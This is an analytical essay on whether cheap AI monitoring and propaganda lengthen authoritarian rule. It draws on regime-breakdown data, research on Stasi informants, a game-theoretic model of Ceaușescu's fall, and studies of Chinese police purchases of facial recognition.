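# Does cheap AI opinion monitoring and tailored propaganda make authoritarian regimes more durable?

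## What rulers need to know, and how authoritarian regimes end

An authoritarian regime is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Some of these regimes hold no elections, while others, which political scientists call electoral autocracies, hold unfair ones. Nearly half of the world's population lives under non-democratic rule, according to *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024), a survey of research on how such regimes work.

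Authoritarian rulers have always needed to find out what their subjects think, and they have paid large numbers of people to do it. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of that work far more cheaply. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can read and sort millions of messages and write new ones for particular readers. Other AI systems can recognize faces in a crowd. Scholars disagree about whether any of this helps a regime last.

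### Why opinion matters to a ruler, and why fear hides it

A ruler who cannot lose an election can still benefit from knowing public opinion. If he knows what people are angry about, he can make a small concession on that issue instead of much broader ones. If he knows who is angry, the police can arrest a few organisers instead of firing on a large crowd. He can also use public opinion to monitor his own officials. A governor who steals relief money is unlikely to report the theft, but the people who didn't receive the money might, if they were not too afraid.

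Authoritarian states have therefore built many channels for learning such things. Egorov and Sonin point out that dictators use even rigged elections to gather information and discipline bureaucrats. Security agencies also gather information, and most of their work is preventive repression, which means stopping or detaining likely opponents before they act. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) that these agencies concentrate on people with some power or following, such as party officials, army officers, union leaders and journalists. Some also pay informers to watch ordinary citizens, but many dictatorships can't afford to.

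Cost is only part of what makes it hard for rulers to learn what people think. The most discontented people also have the most reason to hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means saying in public what is safe instead of what one believes. It misleads neighbours as well as rulers. Each discontented person sees others who seem loyal and assumes he is alone, so a regime can look solid until the week when enough people discover that others share their discontent.

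Another economist, Ronald Wintrobe, described the ruler's side of the problem as the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler represses people, the less open opposition he faces, but the less he can trust the reports he receives, because people hide their discontent. Egorov and Sonin write that dictators, almost as a rule, end up in an "informational vacuum" among loyal but incompetent staff, and that the bodies that should collect and check information often have a structure that prevents it. Rulers therefore lose information both when citizens hide their views and when officials filter them, and a technology might fix one of these problems without affecting the other.

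### The ways a regime ends

How much this ignorance harms a ruler depends on what brings regimes down. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group the leaders come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policies. A regime ends when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when another group takes power by force and follows different rules, or when the ruling group itself markedly changes the rules. They identified 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. In their later book, Geddes and colleagues broke down the endings as follows.

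| Route | Share of endings, 1946–2010 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 35% | A few officers, usually for a day or two |
| Election won by someone the regime did not back | 26% | Close to half of all adults, at little risk to each |
| Popular uprising | 17% | Large, mostly unarmed crowds, for days or months |
| Insurgency | 8% | Armed fighters, sometimes for years |
| Rule change by insiders | 8% | A decision of the ruling group, such as universal suffrage |
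| Foreign imposition | 4% | Usually invasion |
| End of the state | 2% | Break-up, absorption or loss of control over the territory |

The table has no separate row for negotiated reform. Some cases count as rule changes by insiders and others as elections, because some departing regimes, most of them military, organised fair elections to decide who would succeed them. Failed succession has no row either, because a botched handover is counted under whatever ended the regime, but it is a common weakness. A ruler without an heir risks a struggle over who will replace him, and an heir with real power may turn on him. Egorov and Sonin list Egypt, Libya and Tunisia among the countries whose ageing leaders put off sharing power with a successor until their plans failed. Ruling parties that regularly replaced their top leaders, such as Mexico's until 1994, handled succession better.

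Autocrats today have more reason to fear a popular revolt than their predecessors had in 1970, while coups account for a smaller share of their exits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, counted how individual leaders lost office, which is not always when a regime ends. Coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than one in ten in the decade to 2012. The share who left amid a revolt tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 per cent, and reached a quarter in 2010–2012, though those three years include the Arab uprisings and are a poor guide to a trend. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, followed more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. They found earlier peaks of uprisings around 1848 and in the 1920s, which suggests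 waves more than a steady rise.

Opponents also choose among the ways to end a regime. Geddes and colleagues found a yearly rate of coup attempts of 9.6 per cent in dictatorships that let several parties compete, however unfairly, and 14.0 per cent in other dictatorships. They attribute the gap to opponents picking the method that is most likely to succeed and least dangerous to them if it fails. Other differences between the two groups may explain part of it. If their explanation is broadly right, a state that makes protest impossible may push some of its enemies towards a coup.

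Mass protests can also lead insiders to turn against a ruler. According to Geddes and colleagues, a member of the inner circle weighs loyalty against defection. If he stays loyal, he can count on posts and favours while the regime survives, and perhaps something afterwards if it falls. If he defects, he may win a place under new rulers, but only if the old regime falls and the new one turns out as he hoped. He also suffers for opposing the regime, most of all if it survives. A huge demonstration makes everyone think, at the same moment, that the regime is less likely to survive. Those who defect early can also expect better treatment from the opposition than those who stay longer. Preventing large demonstrations may therefore prevent some coups as well.

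### Measuring durability

Durability is how long a regime lasts. A convenient measure of it is the yearly breakdown rate, the percentage of regimes in place at the start of a year that have ended by the close of that year. In the 2014 data of Geddes and colleagues, the rate was about 2 per cent for monarchies and about 13 per cent for military regimes. Across all types, the median regime lasted 14 years.

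If a regime's yearly risk of falling, *p*, never changed, the share of regimes still standing after *n* years would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and a median life of 14 years would imply a risk of just under 5 per cent. A technology that lowered the risk from 5 to 4 per cent would lengthen the median life from about 13½ years to 17. That would matter a great deal to a ruler, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. Of 60 regimes in place at the start of a decade, roughly 20 would fall by its end instead of 24, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

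Popular uprisings account for 17 per cent of the endings in the table, so a tool that had prevented all of them and changed nothing else would have cut a 5 per cent yearly risk of ending to about 4.2 per cent. This rough estimate probably understates the gain today, because uprisings have become more frequent since the Cold War and because mass protest lies behind some coups and lost elections. It overstates the gain wherever opponents would have found another way to remove the regime.

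Authoritarian regimes often survive the fall of a leader. When Islamist extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle and the regime continued. Geddes and colleagues date its end to 2012, the year after Mubarak resigned, when the officers' candidate lost a presidential election. Across all authoritarian regimes since the Second World War, about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, and Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Leaders lasted about seven years on average, half as long as regimes. Treating every leader's fall as the end of a regime would therefore make authoritarian rule seem more fragile than it is.

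Results also depend on how researchers count regimes. Geddes and colleagues treat the Iranian monarchy of 1925 to 1979 as one regime. Djuve and colleagues split it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, because they think the way Iran chose its rulers changed each time. Over the same countries and years, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 authoritarian regimes and 207 democratic periods. A claim that some tool adds years to a regime's life is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it is based on.

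### What AI makes cheaper

Discussions of digital repression often conflate several activities that have different costs. Opinion monitoring means collecting and summarising what a population says, without needing to identify anyone, to learn what it thinks and where unrest may start. The main expense used to be paying people to read, but language models now do much of the reading. Surveillance means watching identifiable people. Its main expense was the labour of finding and following one person among millions, which face recognition and phone tracking reduce.

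Censorship blocks or deletes what a regime does not want people to see, and AI reduces the staff needed to judge posts. Propaganda tries to persuade or distract people. One method is flooding, which drowns unwelcome information in large amounts of other content. Another is tailored propaganda, which uses data about a particular person or group to write messages for them. Both methods used to need many writers. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a special issue of a political science journal, treats "automated hyper-personalization" as the main thing AI adds to older digital tools. The phrase covers predictions, decisions and content that a system fits to each individual using data about them.

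Cameras, officers and concessions remain expensive even when AI is cheap. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as one layer on top of biometric databases, internet filters and payment systems, and in China also on top of neighbourhood committees and local police stations that are much older than any of these. It credits AI with adding speed, scale and the capacity to adapt through constant feedback. Candour is harder to obtain, because a ruler who can process a million posts in an hour still sees only what people were willing to write.

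### Two hypotheses

The argument that AI removes the old limits on control starts with cost. Many dictatorships could not afford to watch ordinary people, and opposition grew where they weren't watching. Software can monitor those places. It can also record what people do, such as whom they call and where they travel, which is harder to fake than an answer to an official's question. If so, the dictator's dilemma eases, because the ruler no longer relies on what frightened people tell him. He can also rely less on open violence, which risks turning bystanders and soldiers against him. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* similarly says that control becomes less conspicuous, less overtly coercive and less expensive.

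Sceptics reply that AI has the same gaps in its information as the regime that uses it, and may widen them. A system learns to recognise dissent from examples, but censorship and fear have already removed many of them from the data, a difficulty known as the authoritarian data problem. People who know that a machine reads their messages learn what to leave out. Officials who used to slant their reports can choose which data to enter and which summary to send to their superiors. Carrozza and colleagues add that visible surveillance and censorship can erode public trust, and that deleting a post can alert people that something has happened.

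Their main evidence comes from China, where the China Dissent Monitor, a database of protests, has recorded more protests as digital control has tightened. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because there might have been even more protests without the controls, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge, and a strike over unpaid wages need not threaten a regime. They also suspect that AI helps most in governments that are still becoming authoritarian. Those governments can now buy parts of a system that China took decades to build. If they are right, studying only long-established dictatorships would miss much of the effect.

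### What evidence would tell them apart

Much of the argument goes wrong because people confuse whether a tool works, whether it reduces unrest, and whether it helps the regime last longer. A tool works if it makes few errors, whether false positives (harmless people or posts flagged as threats) or false negatives (real threats it misses). Even an accurate tool may not reduce unrest, because unpaid workers have the same grievance whether or not the police know their names. And years of quiet may not make a regime last longer. It can still fall to a coup, or the small protests that would have warned the ruler can disappear while anger builds towards a large one.

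To test accuracy, researchers can check where the errors occur. If AI removes the old limits on what rulers can know, its estimates of opinion should stay accurate as fear increases. If AI inherits those limits, it should miss discontent most often among the people and on the subjects where candour is most dangerous. To test the effect on unrest, researchers can compare similar districts that acquired a tool at different times, counting large and small protests separately. Fewer of both would favour the view that control has improved. Fewer small protests, with sudden large ones in between, would suggest that the tool's main effect was to make people hide their discontent.

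The effect on durability is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing whole regimes, and those that buy AI differ from those that don't. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes are more likely to break down in poor countries and in those with slow-growing or shrinking economies. A rich state with a large AI budget would therefore probably outlast a poor one without it, even if the software did nothing. A frightened ruler may also buy the most equipment and fall anyway, which could make AI look less effective than it is. A fair comparison has to account for both possibilities and cover many years. The two datasets end in 2010 and 2016, before language models could do any of this work well.

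## East Germany and Romania in 1989: the cost and the blind spots of informants

East Germany, the communist state that lasted from 1949 to 1990, relied on people for surveillance that AI can now partly do. It is a good baseline because many of its files survive, so researchers can work out what surveillance cost when people did all of it and compare that with what the leadership gained.

East Germany's regime founded its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, in February 1950. In June 1953 a wave of strikes and demonstrations took the regime by surprise, and Soviet forces had to help put them down. The Stasi expanded substantially afterwards and came to depend on informers, ordinary citizens who secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

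### What it took to watch a country

In the 1980s, East Germany's Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers, or 0.5 and 0.84 per cent of the population (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, 2019). Together they made up roughly one East German in 75. At that ratio, a country of 1.4 billion people would need about 19 million staff and informers.

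Steinert (2022), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, gives a higher figure of one informer for every 89 citizens, or about 1.1 per cent. Neither study explains the gap. Part of it may come from loyal officials, who make up about a fifth of the informers in Steinert's breakdown. Lichter and colleagues describe a similar group as a separate category that did little spying.

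Far fewer people were actively spying on suspected opponents. Almost a fifth of Steinert's informers only provided logistical support. According to Lichter and colleagues, active spies made up 0.38 per cent of residents in the average county, and between 0.12 and 1.03 per cent across counties. Stasi officers picked these people themselves, usually turned away volunteers and rarely forced anyone to cooperate. Some informers believed in the cause, and others wanted benefits such as career help. They kept their normal jobs and regularly met their officer in secret.

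A language model could have read and summarised the informants' reports for almost nothing, but the state would still have needed people to report what their friends said in private. Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist who spent 15 years in communist archives for his book *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that China had more secret-police informants than East Germany, and that it still needs them despite its cameras and its monitoring of social media. He said the automated data often leave it unclear whether someone has subversive intentions, so the state needs people to interpret them. Language models have since become much better at interpreting text, but they still have access only to what people write or say within reach of a device.

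### What went missing on the way up

An informer's report went to an officer in one of 209 county offices, then to a district office, and then to the ministry in Berlin. The head of a district office was fully responsible for securing his territory, so he had a reason to soften news of growing discontent there, which could count against him. Local officials in China have similar reasons to hide bad news today. AI that monitors subordinates might make bad news harder to hide. The minister, Erich Mielke, and the party's general secretary made the major decisions in private meetings, so few other people could question what Mielke passed on.

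The Stasi also watched some districts much more closely than others. Karl-Marx-Stadt had 11 per cent of the population but about a third of the people under constant monitoring. Magdeburg had 8 per cent of the population and 17 per cent of the tapped telephone conversations. Historians cited by Lichter and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the strength of local opposition and the presence of important factories, and partly to the zeal of local officers. A large number of files on a district could therefore reflect strong opposition there or the ambition of the local Stasi chief.

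People also hid their views, and Communist leaders knew this. A Bulgarian polling centre's surveys found 90 to 92 per cent agreement with official policy. A former employee told Dimitrov that the pollsters had warned the leadership that this couldn't be true, "and they knew it". Dimitrov discusses this exchange in CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023) and says that leaders paid more attention to the level of opposition in such polls than to the level of support. The polls grew more accurate in the 1980s, in East Germany as well as Bulgaria, because people had become less afraid, so rulers got their best survey data when they were losing their hold on the population.

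Complaints were a better source. Dimitrov considers them free of preference falsification because a citizen who wants a flat or an unpaid pension has to describe the problem truthfully. This applies much more to housing and wages than to politics, since he also says that strictly political complaints were rare and could bring punishment. The number of complaints fell as the regimes approached collapse, though Dimitrov had expected it to rise, and party insiders interpreted the fall as a loss of trust. One Bulgarian administrator who had received very few complaints remarked that either the authorities had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted them. An analyst who only counted complaints, by hand or with software, would have concluded that the public was growing more content.

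Other methods produced material that nobody could use. East German officials systematically collected anti-regime jokes, and Bulgarian state security wrote at least one report on people's dreams. But a person who tells a joke about the leader may only want a laugh. From the 1960s, Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, asked the authorities not to prosecute people for such jokes.

The regimes' most persistent gap in information was about ethnic and religious minorities. Dimitrov found that neither Bulgaria nor China could recruit enough informants among them, and that few of them sent in complaints. Both states resorted to repression and forced assimilation. The regimes had the fewest informants among the groups they most needed to watch, since minorities were also the first to rebel, as Matovski (2024) notes in *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, a review of the book.

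### What the information changed

Informers changed how the Stasi treated people. Steinert compared East German counties in the mid-1980s by the number of informers per person under preliminary investigation, the stage at which the Stasi suspected someone but had not yet classed them as an opponent. Counties with more informers per suspect imprisoned fewer people for political reasons the following year. They also used what the Stasi called decomposition more, harassment that the victim could not trace. Officers sent anonymous love letters to break up marriages, spread rumours, ruined careers, and entered flats to remove objects so that the occupants felt they were losing control.

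Steinert offers two explanations. First, a regime determined to catch every opponent will imprison doubtful cases, so better information reduces the number of people it imprisons by mistake. Second, when people assume the police will find them out, public punishment adds little deterrence, so the regime can act secretly and avoid the anger that arrests provoke.

Both are plausible, although the evidence for them comes mostly from comparing different counties. Informer numbers within each county changed too little over time for Steinert to usefully compare a county with itself. He did adjust for the number of people the Stasi already regarded as opponents, which removes one obvious source of error. If the pattern is real, a fall in arrests after a government buys better monitoring could mean repression has become harder to see.

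The same network of informers did lasting damage to East German society. Stasi district offices set their own surveillance strategies, while the civil authorities in each district only carried out orders from Berlin. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have the same laws and similar economies but different numbers of informers. Lichter and colleagues compared such counties, using surveys that followed people after reunification and assigning each person to the county where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell.

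They compared counties one standard deviation apart in informer density, a gap of a little over a third of the average density. Where density was higher, trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower and a measure of cooperative behaviour was 0.18 standard deviations lower. People earned 84 euros a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote.

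This distrust both helped and harmed the regime. People who suspect their friends find it hard to organise, and historians describe independent discussion in East Germany as confined to very small groups. But if distrust reduced incomes before 1989 as it did afterwards, the Stasi was also weakening the economy that the party relied on to buy public acquiescence. The economic harm before 1989 is an inference, because Lichter and colleagues measured incomes only after the regime had gone.

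### Did the regime fall from ignorance?

One account of 1989 emphasises preference falsification, the hiding of one's real views in public, which in Kuran's view is why revolutions take everyone by surprise. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann made a related argument about East Germany in 1994. According to the summary in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024), it was only after people had turned out to protest that East Germans commonly understood how widespread discontent was.

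Dimitrov argues that the East European regimes knew their popularity was eroding fast, and he attributes the events of 1989 to their "incapacity to act on the information that was available". A ruler who knows what people want still needs money to provide it, and arresting only a few troublemakers works only if the population is afraid enough. By the late 1980s, Bulgaria's economy was heading into crisis, and its people had lost so much of their fear that only mass repression could have contained them, but the state lacked the forces for it.

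Matovski reports that Zhivkov was well informed about public discontent and about a plot against him in the Politburo, the party's top committee, but could not save his 35-year rule. He adds that the plotters found the courage to act only after reading the security services' own reports on the public mood. Those reports showed his rivals that he was weak. In the terms that Geddes and colleagues use for insiders deciding whether to defect, they gave several of them the same estimate of his chances at the same time.

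Dimitrov is wary of memoirs, and his evidence is stronger. He read documents that officials wrote for one another and leaders' notes in the margins, which often show who saw a report and how they reacted. But he studies Bulgaria and China more closely than East Germany or Romania. Matovski includes East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, among those who fell despite a very capable surveillance apparatus, but that does not establish that Honecker believed the information he received.

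The two accounts concern different kinds of knowledge, so they conflict less than they seem to. Secret police can discover that most people are unhappy, but predicting the week in which people will act is much harder. The people themselves don't know yet, because it depends on what each person thinks the others will do. On this evidence, hidden opinion helps explain the timing of the East German collapse and why it came as a surprise. It explains less about why the regime could not recover, since by then the leaders had plenty of information and few good options.

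China's leaders also faced mass protests in 1989, and they crushed them. Dimitrov says that the men who planned the palace coups in Eastern Europe that summer saw this and judged that force would not keep them in power, because their own populations were no longer afraid enough. In Matovski's summary, Dimitrov also argues more broadly that China's party had the simpler task of ruling a mainly rural society, while the East European regimes governed advanced industrial societies badly. On either explanation, better knowledge of public opinion was not the reason China's regime survived when the others fell.

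### Ceaușescu's last speech, and a model of it

Romania is a better candidate for a regime that fell because it didn't know what its people thought. In August 1968 Nicolae Ceaușescu denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia to a cheering crowd of tens of thousands in Bucharest's Palace Square. When he came out to condemn unrest in Timișoara in December 1989, the crowd that party officials had hastily assembled jeered him, and video of the speech shows his shock. He and his wife Elena were executed four days later.

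Gehlbach and colleagues open with this scene and then build a mathematical model of the dictator's dilemma. The model has two players, a ruler and an opposition, and each values holding power at 1. The ruler is either popular or unpopular with the citizens, but neither player knows which. The game has three steps.

1. Both players see a public signal, such as the behaviour of a crowd. A popular ruler always sees support. An unpopular one sometimes sees discontent and sometimes sees false support.
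2. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which is costly.
3. The opposition sees whether he has mobilised and decides whether to challenge him, which is costly too.

The ruler loses power only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised and faces a challenge.

Repression has two effects in this game. The direct effect is to make mobilisation cheaper, because the forces are already on the payroll and the ruler need not call up conscripts of doubtful loyalty. The other, which Gehlbach and colleagues name after Wintrobe, is to make false support more common. If citizens weigh the discomfort of lying against the punishment for honesty, more of them will lie as the punishment grows.

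If the public signal shows discontent, both players know that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises and the opposition stays at home. If the signal shows support, the outcome depends on how repressive the regime is. Under mild repression the support is probably real, so the opposition does not challenge the ruler and he does not need to mobilise. Under very heavy repression neither side trusts the show of support much, but mobilising takes little effort, so the ruler mobilises and survives. Between these extremes, if the ruler was unlikely enough to be popular to begin with, both sides take a risk. The ruler treats the support as genuine and does not mobilise, while the opposition treats it as false and challenges him. Gehlbach and colleagues see Ceaușescu as a ruler who took this risk and fell because the support was false.

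### A worked example

Suppose the ruler is popular with probability 0.4 and mounting a challenge reduces the opposition's payoff by 0.5. If the ruler mobilises, he keeps power, which is worth 1 to him, but mobilising reduces his payoff by 0.7, leaving him with 0.3. If he does not mobilise, the opposition will challenge him if it believes the probability that he is unpopular is above 0.5.

Let *q* be the probability that an unpopular ruler sees false support. When the signal shows support, Bayes' rule gives the chance that he really is popular:

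0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × *q*)

In a milder regime, where *q* is 0.5, this comes to 0.57. The chance that he is unpopular is 0.43, which is too low to justify a challenge, so he survives without mobilising. When the signal shows discontent, he mobilises and also survives, so he always stays in power.

In a harsher regime, where *q* is 0.9, the chance that the ruler is popular falls to 0.43 and the opposition challenges. He could mobilise for a payoff of 0.3, but he doesn't, because not mobilising gives him a 0.43 chance of keeping power with no deduction from his payoff. His overall chance of survival is 46 per cent, since he survives if he is popular (0.4), or if he is unpopular and the public shows it in time for him to mobilise (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06).

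The comparison isolates the effect of fear on information because it holds fixed how much the ruler loses by mobilising. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, a harsher regime would also lose less by mobilising. If mobilising left this ruler with more than 0.43, he would mobilise and always survive.

### Telling the ruler the truth

If the harsher regime has a monitoring system that lets only the ruler learn whether he is popular, the players sometimes randomise. This setup goes beyond the main model, but *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma* (comradeS, 2026), an AI-written replication of the published article, reports that an online appendix to that article also gives the ruler private information, with the same result.

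A popular ruler never needs to mobilise. If an unpopular ruler always mobilised, the opposition could assume that any ruler who had not mobilised was popular and leave him alone. An unpopular ruler would then do better not to mobilise, because he would pass for a popular one. But if unpopular rulers never mobilised, the opposition would always challenge, and an unpopular ruler would do better to mobilise. In the only stable outcome, an unpopular ruler mobilises some of the time, the opposition challenges rulers who have not mobilised some of the time, and neither can predict what the other will do.

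The numbers follow from making each side indifferent between its options. False support appears with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The opposition is indifferent when a ruler who shows support and has not mobilised is equally likely to be popular or bluffing, so the total probability of a bluff must be 0.4. An unpopular ruler who sees false support therefore bluffs with probability 0.4 / 0.54, or about 0.74. He is indifferent when bluffing also gives him 0.3, so the opposition must challenge with probability 0.7. The ruler loses power with probability 0.54 × 0.74 × 0.7, or about 0.28, and survives 72 per cent of the time.

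If the system showed everyone his true popularity, the ruler could not bluff. He would mobilise whenever he was unpopular and always survive. His expected payoff would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, the same as when he alone knows. The payoffs are equal because a ruler who is willing to bluff does no better on average by bluffing than by mobilising. When he bluffs, he sometimes avoids having to mobilise but risks losing office.

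Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that the dilemma arises largely from the opposition's beliefs as well as the ruler's, and propose a different remedy, an election that the ruler manipulates but can still lose. Under the best design in the example, a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins 74 per cent of the time, which makes a win just credible enough to stop a challenge. The table compares the results.

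| Regime and information | Ruler survives | Ruler's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Milder regime, public signal only | 100% | 0.79 |
| Harsher regime, public signal only | 46% | 0.42 |
| Harsher regime, ruler alone learns the truth | 72% | 0.58 |
| Harsher regime, everyone learns the truth | 100% | 0.58 |
| Harsher regime, managed election | 86% | 0.82 |

This ruler gains less from perfect private intelligence than from an election he might lose. In the milder regime he gains nothing from it, because false support already deters the opposition, and telling everyone the truth there would cut his payoff from 0.79 to 0.58. The election works only because an unpopular ruler sometimes loses it. A broadcaster that always praised him would change nobody's mind. Tools such as elections can also allow for more repression, according to the abstract of the version that Gehlbach and colleagues published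 in 2026. In the model, this happens when a repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard to build.

These figures all depend on mobilisation never failing. Suppose soldiers are so unreliable that an unpopular ruler who mobilises and is then challenged loses more than half the time. An opposition that knows he is unpopular will now challenge him even if he mobilises. He would be giving up 0.7 for a less than even chance of keeping something worth 1, so he does not mobilise. In the harsher regime he then survives only when he is popular, which is 40 per cent of the time. That figure is the same whether nobody knows how popular he is, he alone knows or everyone does, so the monitoring system is worthless to him. A managed election would still keep him in power 80 per cent of the time, because it needs no soldiers.

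The events of 1989 look more like this last version. Petar Mladenov, who replaced Zhivkov, said during a large protest that December that it would be better if the tanks came. They didn't, and Dimitrov thinks the crews might have disobeyed. Ceaușescu did send tanks in Romania, and he fell anyway. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, however, mobilisation comes before the challenge, while Ceaușescu mobilised once the revolt was under way. An earlier warning might have helped him, but only if the army had been willing to act on it.

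## Facial recognition and local protest in China

Chinese police forces buy facial recognition from private firms, and China's finance ministry publishes many of the contracts, so researchers can compare where and when police bought the technology with records of local protests. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) did this in *AI-tocracy* for China's prefectures, the level of government between the province and the county. They call their results the first direct evidence on the political consequences of AI.

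### Purchases follow unrest

Beraja and colleagues took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sales by 7,837 facial recognition firms, and identified 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

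"Unrest" in this data includes protests, but also demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. In the average prefecture and quarter, only about one in four events was a protest.

When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter. One standard deviation is about 18 events in a quarter, compared with an average of 2.4, because a few places account for most of the events. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and most in the quarter after it, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to events more than anticipating them. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

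Equipment also seems to go to restive places in Tibet. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports that Tibet Watch, a campaign group, used police tenders to document drone fleets there for "stability maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest.

### Using the weather to estimate an effect

Local governments buy more AI where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused the unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects unrest but has nothing to do with police budgets. A storm can keep people at home, while extreme weather can cause hardship that leads them to protest.

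1. They took 18 daily weather measurements for each prefecture and combined them with one another and with a marker for days when unrest occurred elsewhere in China.
2. A statistical procedure called LASSO selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The top one was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.
3. They added up the predictions for each quarter to measure how conducive the weather had been to unrest.
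4. They checked whether conducive weather produced less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

In simplified form, the equation they estimated is:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × AI) + other factors

"AI" is the stock of facial recognition contracts that local security agencies had signed by the previous quarter. The other factors include lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country. If facial recognition reduces unrest in conducive weather, *c* should be negative. Beraja and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23, so in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, unrest rose about a quarter less in response to conducive weather.

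That does not mean a quarter fewer protests. The table shows the level of unrest that the estimates imply, in standard deviations above or below the level for average weather and an average stock of AI.

| Weather | Average stock of AI | One standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less conducive to unrest (by one standard deviation) | −0.92 | −0.70 |
| Average | 0 | −0.01 |
| More conducive to unrest (by one standard deviation) | 0.92 | 0.68 |

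Extra facial recognition makes almost no difference to unrest in average weather. In weather that discourages protest, the equation implies more unrest where there is more AI, though Beraja and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant. They found that where there is more AI, unrest rises less sharply in weather that favours it, which is weaker evidence than a fall in the usual level of unrest would be.

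The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction in the weather's effect to a reduction of about half. The result is stronger where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. A one-standard-deviation increase in the two together cut the weather's effect by more than half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which makes sense because police can do little with hours of footage they can't search quickly.

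Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to test whether unrest causes facial recognition purchases. This gave an estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, larger than the 0.2 from the simple comparison. But the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, close to the simple comparison.

### Could something else explain it?

A rich city may cope better with storms, have better officials and buy more AI. Beraja and colleagues tested for this by looking at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. If good government were the cause, those purchases should also go with less unrest. Their estimated effect was much smaller than that of police AI, at −0.04, and not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the good-government explanation, but the estimate for police AI is so imprecise that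 chance could account for the difference between the two.

Police forces may also have expanded in other ways after unrest, but controlling for police hiring left the result almost unchanged. Ambitious leaders might also have bought AI and suppressed unrest by other means, so Beraja and colleagues tested whether the weather's effect depended on how likely local leaders were to win promotion, and found no clear pattern. Neither check covers informants, neighbourhood workers or cash payments to protesters. A frightened local government might have increased all of these in the same months it bought software, and they would not appear in a database of technology contracts.

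Counting events from news reports can also mislead, because if cameras help police disperse a crowd before anyone reports on it, the count falls even though people still protested. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, that totals from Radio Free Asia's reports are similar, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which are probably censored to different degrees. These are reasonable defences for 2014 to 2020, but they don't rule out the possibility that police dispersed some protests before anyone could report them.

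Surveillance may also have moved some protests elsewhere. A worker who expects the cameras in one city to identify him can complain in the next city, or in Beijing. Suppose two similar prefectures would each have had 10 events, and surveillance in one drives 1.5 of them to the other. The counts become 8.5 and 11.5, so the prefecture with cameras appears to have about a quarter less unrest than the other, although the total hasn't changed. The main article reports no test for this. Its quarterly counts do account for protests delayed by a few days, but not for those delayed by a year.

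Facial recognition probably helped Chinese police contain local unrest when conditions favoured it, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Beraja and colleagues describe AI as a component of China's coercive capacity, but do not regard it as the main source of the country's political stability.

### What the police contracts did for the firms

The other half of *AI-tocracy* concerns the companies. Beraja and colleagues call a contract politically motivated if a security agency signed it just after a quarter of above-median unrest. In the two years after its first such contract, a firm produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of them were for commercial customers. Firms that won other government contracts in places with as much unrest gained 4 to 10 fewer products, depending on the method. Firms with politically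 motivated contracts were also more likely to start exporting.

One likely reason is that a firm working for the police gets access to huge collections of face data, as well as steady income, and can use what it learns from the data to build products for shops and banks. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other facial recognition firms lost out, although they could not tell whether the industry drew talent away from other kinds of AI. They counted registered products and major upgrades, so their figures are a weak measure of quality.

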